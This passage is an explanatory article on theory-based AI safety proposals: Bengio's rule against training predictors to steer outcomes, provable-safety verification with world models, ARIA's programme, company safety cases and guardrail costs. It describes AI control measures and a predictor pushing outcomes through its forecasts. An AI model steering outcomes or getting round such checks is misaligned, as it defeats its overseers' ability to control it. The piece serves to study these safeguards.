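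A rule about how to train is also easier to enforce than a rule about what a network has learned. Engineers can read their training code to check whether it rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. Bengio and colleagues also give a stricter, mathematical version of this rule, which roughly requires training to treat equally likely futures alike. They admit it would be hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and they have not worked out exactly how the two versions relate. Even the stricter version allows some steering. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down at random and the Predictor's forecasts influence it. The rule prevents the Predictor from always pushing the number toward 5, because −5 is equally likely, but still allows it to push the number toward 0.

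The most demanding proposal is to refuse to run an AI system unless a proof shows that it is safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, describe three things that such a proof requires:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect the world
- a specification of which outcomes are acceptable
- a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification in the world model

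ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, launched the Safeguarded AI programme around the same idea, with Dalrymple as its director. The braking rule checked with KeYmaera X is a small working example of the idea. Its world model is a few equations of motion, its specification is that the car never hits the obstacle, and the theorem prover is the verifier.

The world model is the hardest of these to supply for a general-purpose system. Suppose a verifier proves that an action has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm according to the model. If there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, and the action would then cause harm half the time, the real risk is about 0.5%. A better verifier cannot reduce that figure. The approach is therefore most useful where designers can describe the environment well, as with vehicles and some industrial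 machines. For an agent with internet access, the model would have to include how people respond to what the agent writes.

### Have leading companies adopted any of this?

Companies have adopted the format of a safety case more readily than the theory. Buhl and colleagues report that by 2025, Google DeepMind had committed to producing safety cases for future models that reach certain capability levels, while Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to similar documents. These commitments do not require a theorem, and a company can base its case entirely on tests and monitoring.

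*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes research on alignment safety cases for focusing mostly on arguments made after developers have built a system. In established safety engineering, the case develops alongside the system and influences its design. A company that begins its case after training can still decide not to release a model, but it has missed the chance to choose a training method that the available theorems cover.

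Resolution acknowledges that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their largest models. It says that safety research at the companies is mostly empirical and covers too few ideas, which is one reason it chose to stay independent. Some people at the companies are sympathetic. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks it is broadly fine to fix failures as they appear in today's systems, but wants better methods before AI systems start building their own successors.

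These proposals have substantial drawbacks. A company that followed the Scientist AI rules throughout could not train its main model on the results of the model's actions, which is how developers teach agents to complete long tasks. Bengio and colleagues argue that their Predictor could in principle learn everything a language model learns from the same data and computing power, but they have not tested this. Debate requires extra computation for every action and continued training while the system is in use. Guardrails also block some useful answers. The Scientist AI guardrail is based on the assumption that withholding an answer is safe, which may be false when a doctor needs one urgently. A company that accepted all these drawbacks alone could lose customers to competitors that did not.

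Doing without theory also has drawbacks. Resolution argues that the companies' current methods work but give little idea of when they will stop working. If so, a company may learn about a failure only after releasing a model to millions of people. In fields such as aviation, regulators require evidence of safety from every manufacturer, so a careful company does not have to compete with rivals that do not gather it.

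A separate guardrail is probably the easiest of these proposals for companies to adopt, since they could keep their current models and pay only for an extra check. If the guardrail compares the risk of acting with the risk of not acting, and averages each estimate over 20 sets of possible explanations, it would run the Predictor at least 40 times per action. That might be acceptable before an agent transfers money or changes a hospital's software, but too slow and expensive for every sentence a chatbot writes.
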